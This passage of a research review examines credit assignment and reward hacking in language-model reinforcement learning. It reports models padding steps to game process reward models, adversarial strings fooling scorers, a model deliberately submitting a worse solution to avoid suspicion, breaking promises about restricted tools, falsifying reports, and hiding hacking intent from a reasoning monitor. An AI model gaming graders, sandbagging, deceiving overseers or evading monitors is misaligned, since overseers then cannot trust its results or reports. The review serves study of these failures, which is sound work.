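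The sum form may have collapsed sooner partly because its updates were larger. In the nine-step response, the largest summed return was 2.54, while no min-form return could be larger in magnitude than the worst score, −0.70. RLOO doesn't normalize such differences, so the sum form probably made larger updates. But update size can't explain why the opening steps gained credit under one rule and lost it under the other.

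The min form doesn't give the exact gradient of the minimum either. Suppose the first step of a two-step response scores 0.6. If the second step scores 0.9, the first step is the worst, and the second gets a return of 0. If the second step scores 0.5, it is the worst and gets a return of 0.5, so a weaker second step gets more credit than a stronger one. This does no harm when the worst score is negative, but it might matter once most steps score well.

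Changing the advantage estimator made much less difference. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the min form and both rewards, using four estimators: RLOO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ (which in this test subtracted no baseline) and GAE, the λ-weighted advantage that PPO computes with a critic. All four performed similarly before step 150. REINFORCE++ became unstable around step 220, while GAE learned a little more slowly but was slightly steadier over the last 50 steps. These runs included answer checks, which suppress hacking, so they don't show whether the choice of estimator would change how the model exploits the process scores when there are no answer checks.

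### Rival explanations

The problem that Cheng and colleagues attribute to summation may come from the sum having no upper limit. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a model exploiting summed scores in another way. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained with PPO on a reward for correct answers plus the scores of a process reward model, learned to add steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The reward model scored some of these steps at only 0.12, but every positive score raised the total, and one such response had a return of 146.42.

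Their remedies keep the sum and limit it. One, called Clip, replaces each score *r* with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.5, the scores in the five-step example become 0, 0, 0, −0.8 and −0.8, and the return from the opening step falls from 0.9 to −1.6. The other remedy, Delta, uses differences between the scores of neighboring steps. These largely cancel when added, so padding can't raise the total without limit. Both stabilized training with the same reward models, which suggests that the minimum is only one of several workable rules. Clip and Delta also change the objective.

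However, a limit alone is not enough. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training with a reward that gave 40 percent of its weight to the average step score and 60 percent to a verdict on the whole response. An average can't exceed the highest score, but the number of steps still rose steadily along with the reward, because easy steps pull up a poor average (second row of the table). When the reward used only the verdict, without rules on the format of the answer, models failed the problem they had been given and then appended a different, already solved problem, and the reward model gave them full marks.

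*VeriGate* (2026) argues for summing the scores of current and later steps, which it does within a version of GRPO that also uses a verifier. It argues that later steps provide extra evidence about whether an earlier one was useful, and that one badly judged step can distort a single score for the whole response. Taking the minimum is especially vulnerable to such errors, since one wrongly low score determines the return of every step before it.

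How badly a model exploits process scores depends on how developers trained the reward model, as well as on how the algorithm combines the scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared two reward models in reinforcement learning. One learned from PRM800K with its human labels. The other learned from the same solutions without labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. Training with the labeled reward model was prone to rapid reward hacking. Hacking was rarer and milder with the unlabeled one, but it still occurred.

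### How easily process reward models can be fooled

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks of existing solutions don't test a reward model on solutions written to maximize the score it gives. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how the model will hold up in training.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on two families of open models. Skywork's models predict the chance of success, so the researchers used the score of the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest step score. Rewording a solution barely changed either family's scores, which is the desired result. But deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, even though nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the problem.

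Tiwari and colleagues next searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the average score given by the smaller Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The attack failed on the Qwen model. They suggest that the minimum protected it, because raising the score of one step lowered the scores of others.

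That protection disappeared in reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, with process scores as the only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence promising to solve it step by step. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent, and the trained model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning.

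The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same, to measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so by this measure style accounted for 43 percent of the gain. The rest did not necessarily come from better mathematics, since the reward model might also have given higher scores to the faulty content.

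The two exploits match the last two rows of the invented table, where an empty remark scores highest under the minimum and a good ending can hide earlier errors under the last-step score. But the reward model and the way of combining scores changed together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so it produced few correct solutions to reinforce, which probably made the exploits easier to learn.

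### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take dozens of turns, each containing a whole response and a reply from the environment. GRPO gives every token across those turns the same credit. Zhang describes three groups of methods intended to improve on this.

Turn-level methods estimate a value for each turn. AgentPRM trains a critic with TD learning because sampling many continuations from every turn would require restarting websites or programs each time. SWEET-RL trains a critic that can see information hidden from the agent, such as the correct answer. Turn-PPO treats a complete response as one action.

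Hindsight methods wait until the task is over. In HCAPO, a language model reads the finished record and considers what else the agent could have done at each turn. C3 credits a turn with the difference

cₜ = R(whole record) − R̂(record with turn *t* replaced)

Usually nobody reruns the task with the replacement, so R̂ is a language model's guess. As Zhang stresses, the credit is then only as accurate as that guess.

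Hierarchical methods separate choosing what to do in a turn from choosing the words. ArCHer learns the value of each complete response with TD updates, then uses those values as rewards to train the model's choice of individual tokens. PilotRL passes credit from a plan to its steps and then to tokens. CARL trains only on the turns where the agent was most uncertain, and it matched training on every turn with 72 percent fewer gradient updates.

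AgentPRM and ArCHer bootstrap, which is unusual among language-model methods. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all such methods use Monte Carlo credit. Studies of reward hacking by language models have therefore hardly been able to compare TD targets with full returns, a contrast that is central to credit assignment elsewhere.

For reward hacking, it matters whether a method only redistributes the outcome or adds a new score. GiGPO's comparisons use only task outcomes, so they give the agent no second scorer to fool. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead adds a general-purpose model's judgment of each step to the advantage. IGPO, another method in Zhang's survey, credits a turn with the rise in the estimated log-probability of success:

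cₜ = log P(success | history through turn *t*) − log P(success | history through turn *t* − 1)

If a learned model supplies that estimate, an agent could earn credit by making success look likely. Zhang notes that methods like this one make it harder to distinguish assigning credit from redesigning the reward.

### Studies that measure success but not hacking

Most studies of turn-level credit report only how often the agent succeeds. Zhang audited 42 papers for fair comparisons, training budgets, repeated runs and similar details, but did not check whether they measured reward hacking. Only 10 of the 42 repeated their training runs.

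*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the program that judges a task into separate checks, such as whether a purchase fits the budget, and assigns extra credit to the actions that satisfied or violated each check. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
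|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| VICT with random links between actions and checks | 79.4% | 67.3% |

The last row is a control with the same checks but with credit given to the wrong actions. Nearly all the gain over GRPO disappeared, so where the credit goes clearly affects how well an agent learns.

But the same program supplied the training reward and measured success. If it had a loophole, an agent that found it would score higher. An agent trained with VICT might find the loophole sooner, because VICT directs credit to whatever satisfies the checks. Researchers could test this by leaving the budget check out of the WebShop training reward, keeping it in the final evaluation, and comparing how often agents trained by each method overspend at the same training reward.

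Some reported failures look like reward hacking but may not be. Zhang describes the "echo trap", in which agents trained with GRPO repeatedly call the same tool with the same inputs. The usual explanation is that credit for the whole episode is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. Unless the repetition raises the reward, it is a failure to learn rather than an exploit.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tracks outcome and process rewards separately in agents that edit video over many turns. The agents trained with GRPO on an outcome reward plus a weighted process reward from a judge. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence, which the judge scored highly, and often stopped before committing to a final result.

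The remedy was to change the objective partway through training by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which the agent trained on the outcome alone. On three types of task, this agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for one trained only on the outcome from the start, so the early process scores did little to improve the final result. However, the agent whose process reward was phased out reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than agents whose process reward kept a fixed weight.

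## Reports from large language-model training runs

The companies that train the largest language models often report that their models exploit rewards, but they seldom vary the credit-assignment method or disclose which one they used. Their reports can show that exploitation increased during training, and sometimes that a particular reward or penalty caused it, but not whether another method would have produced less of it.

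*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several examples of reward-seeking. METR, an AI evaluation organization, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the model earned some of its reward by taking the grader into account, but any accurate credit-assignment method could have taught it to do so.

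### Giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on those beliefs. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

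The researchers took saved versions, called checkpoints, from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

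Gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The documents had to describe two parties because models applied beliefs about one party to another. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must favor the style too, so it adopted it.

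Højmark and colleagues first used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor over both users and OpenAI's leadership tended to rise from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

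The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

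In the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. In the late checkpoint, it multiplied them by about 68. The late checkpoint's 87 percent rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the study, describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

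The researchers tested the measure on models whose goals they knew. Three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had learned to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly favored each version's target. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

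### What one run leaves open

OpenAI's account does not name the algorithm behind the o3 run. Even if it did, all the checkpoints come from the same run, so comparing them can't show whether full returns, a critic or a shorter horizon would have changed the trend. The late checkpoint had also trained for longer and was probably more capable. A method that learns faster could look more reward-seeking after the same number of steps merely because the model had learned more.

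The trend toward more reward-seeking may not hold for other runs either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed, but the failed replication weakens the case that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking.

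A run's starting point matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the behavior of the Beam model before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behavior afterward, although training could change how common a behavior was dramatically. The report names its algorithm, GRPO, and gives an equation for how a behavior spreads:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the gain in the behavior's log-weight per batch, π is the share of responses that show it, Ā is their average normalized advantage, and κη is a constant for the whole training recipe. If two exploits have the same average advantage, one that starts in 10 percent of responses initially gains weight ten times as fast as one that starts in 1 percent. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". Two developers who used different estimators on different starting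 models could therefore see different exploits for reasons unrelated to the estimators.

### How training makes a trait more common

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a more general account of why a trait spreads. A trait can be any measurable tendency, such as reasoning about the grader. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can quantify arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

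*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a fixed set of possible responses, it reduces to an exact identity:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, *w* is the response's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The covariance can be positive even if the reward function does not include the trait. The paper's simulation used 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. It kept the reward function fixed and varied a trait's correlation with reward. Under GRPO, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

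The estimator affects the identity through *w*, because credit determines which probabilities rise. Suppose a coding agent decides on its first step whether to open a forbidden file that contains the tests. It opens the file in 20 percent of episodes. It passes in 90 percent of those episodes and 50 percent of the others, so its average reward is 0.58. For simplicity, suppose there is no discounting and each update multiplies the probability of opening the file by 1 plus half the average credit for opening it.

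| How the first step gets credit | Average credit for opening the file | Share that opens it after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Full return minus the average reward | 0.32 | 23.2% |
| One-step TD, accurate critic | 0.32 | 23.2% |
| One-step TD, new critic that always predicts 0.58 | 0 | 20.0% |
| GRPO with large groups | 0.65 | 26.5% |
| Reward for the first step only | 0 | 20.0% |

The new critic and the one-step reward both leave the share unchanged at first. Once the critic learns that episodes with the file open usually end well, the share will grow as it does with full returns. An agent that counts only the first step's reward will never have a reason to open the file. The identity holds in every row, so a covariance measured at one moment would not show whether the estimator is slow or the objective is different.

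GRPO raises the share faster because it divides by σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The Beam report derives a related result, that reward grows at a rate of κησ. Without the division, the rate would be proportional to σ². Dividing by σ gives rarely passed prompts the extra weight that Davis and Recht derived.

Developers who fit such an equation to a run could easily overlook the estimator's role. The Beam team fitted its learning constant to a single run and used it to predict reward gains for components aimed at different principles. A method that doubled every update would just double the constant, but one that credited different responses would change Ā. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to fit the equation to runs that differed only in the estimator. Apollo Research tested its framework across several training pipelines, but pipelines can differ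 in many ways besides the estimator.

### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one, since working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task. As the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at tricks that work in only one of them.

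An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A local trick starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking. Each update in the environment where the trick works adds 0.012 to the logarithm of the trick's weight, and each update in any environment adds 0.010 to the logarithm of reward-seeking's weight. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the trick is about 740 times as common as reward-seeking. If the developer spreads the same 1,000 updates evenly over ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 of them, while reward-seeking gets all 1,000 and ends up about 66 times as common as the trick in each environment.

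The second result depends on reward-seeking learned in one environment carrying over to the others. If updates elsewhere were only a tenth as effective, each local trick would remain about 50 times as common. A comment on *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post with a toy model, raises the same condition. In that model, more varied training could make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for training on automatically checked answers. The equation includes the carry-over explicitly, multiplying the advantage of each response the model learns from by a factor that links that response to the one whose probability is changing.

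The estimator could affect this prediction by changing how much credit reward-seeking gets compared with a local trick, especially if the model considers the grader early in a long task and gets the reward much later. It could also affect how learning transfers between environments, for instance if a critic generalizes from one to another while a group average is computed separately for each prompt. No experiment seems to have varied both the estimator and the number of environments. The Olmo result doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares a model before and after training rather than comparing more varied training with less varied training.

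### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

An OpenAI experiment shows that it matters where a penalty is applied. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a monitor read a model's written reasoning during training and added a penalty to the reward when the monitor detected cheating. When this pressure was strong, the model kept hacking but learned to keep its intent out of its written reasoning, which they call obfuscated reward hacking. They recommend against putting strong optimization pressure on such reasoning.

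A simple example shows why a model might learn this. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.5. The shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it, which is less than an honest attempt, and 1 if it doesn't. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning before acting, it has already incurred the penalty, so taking the shortcut still earns 0.4 more than honest work. Training therefore discourages mentioning the shortcut but still rewards taking it. Using full returns or an accurate critic would lead to the same result, because the flaw is in the reward.

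The estimator could still affect how soon the model stops mentioning its shortcuts. If the model almost always mentions them at first, whole-response credit initially favors honest work, at 0.6 against 0.5. It favors silent shortcuts once the model has sampled enough of them. A critic might speed up this change by predicting a lower reward as soon as the model mentions a shortcut. Baker and colleagues did not compare estimators, so their experiment does not test this.

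Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters that the developer removes after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could prevent hacks, including ones the monitor had not detected, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT assigns learning to parameters, whereas the other methods assign credit to actions, so its success does not show which estimator is safer.

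### What developers would have to publish

The settings of PPO or GRPO can matter as much as the choice between them, so a useful report would specify more than the algorithm. It would include whether training used a critic, how it computed advantages, and whether it normalized or clipped them. It would also include the discount factor, whether an action could get credit for rewards in later turns, and whether training cut off long tasks partway through. Without these details about the horizon, readers could mistake the effect of a different objective for the effect of the advantage estimator.

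Developers would also need to describe the reward in full, including the weights of its parts, any changes during the run, and which text or actions each penalty covered. Baker and colleagues' result would be very hard to interpret without that last detail. If individual reasoning steps were scored, developers would need to report how those scores were combined, because the rule for combining them can determine which exploit a model learns.

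Reports should give the hacking rate alongside the proxy reward at several points in training, with a separate measure of whether the model did the intended task. Readers could then compare models at the same proxy reward. It would also help to report separate hacking rates for exploits of different lengths, because slow credit assignment should matter most for exploits that take many steps.

A developer could get most of this by branching an existing run. It could train several copies of one checkpoint with a critic and several with whole-response credit, using different random seeds but keeping the tasks, reward and horizon the same. It could then use Højmark and colleagues' test to check whether the two groups differed in reward-seeking as well as in hacking. Outside researchers could try this on a smaller scale with Olmo's published checkpoints.
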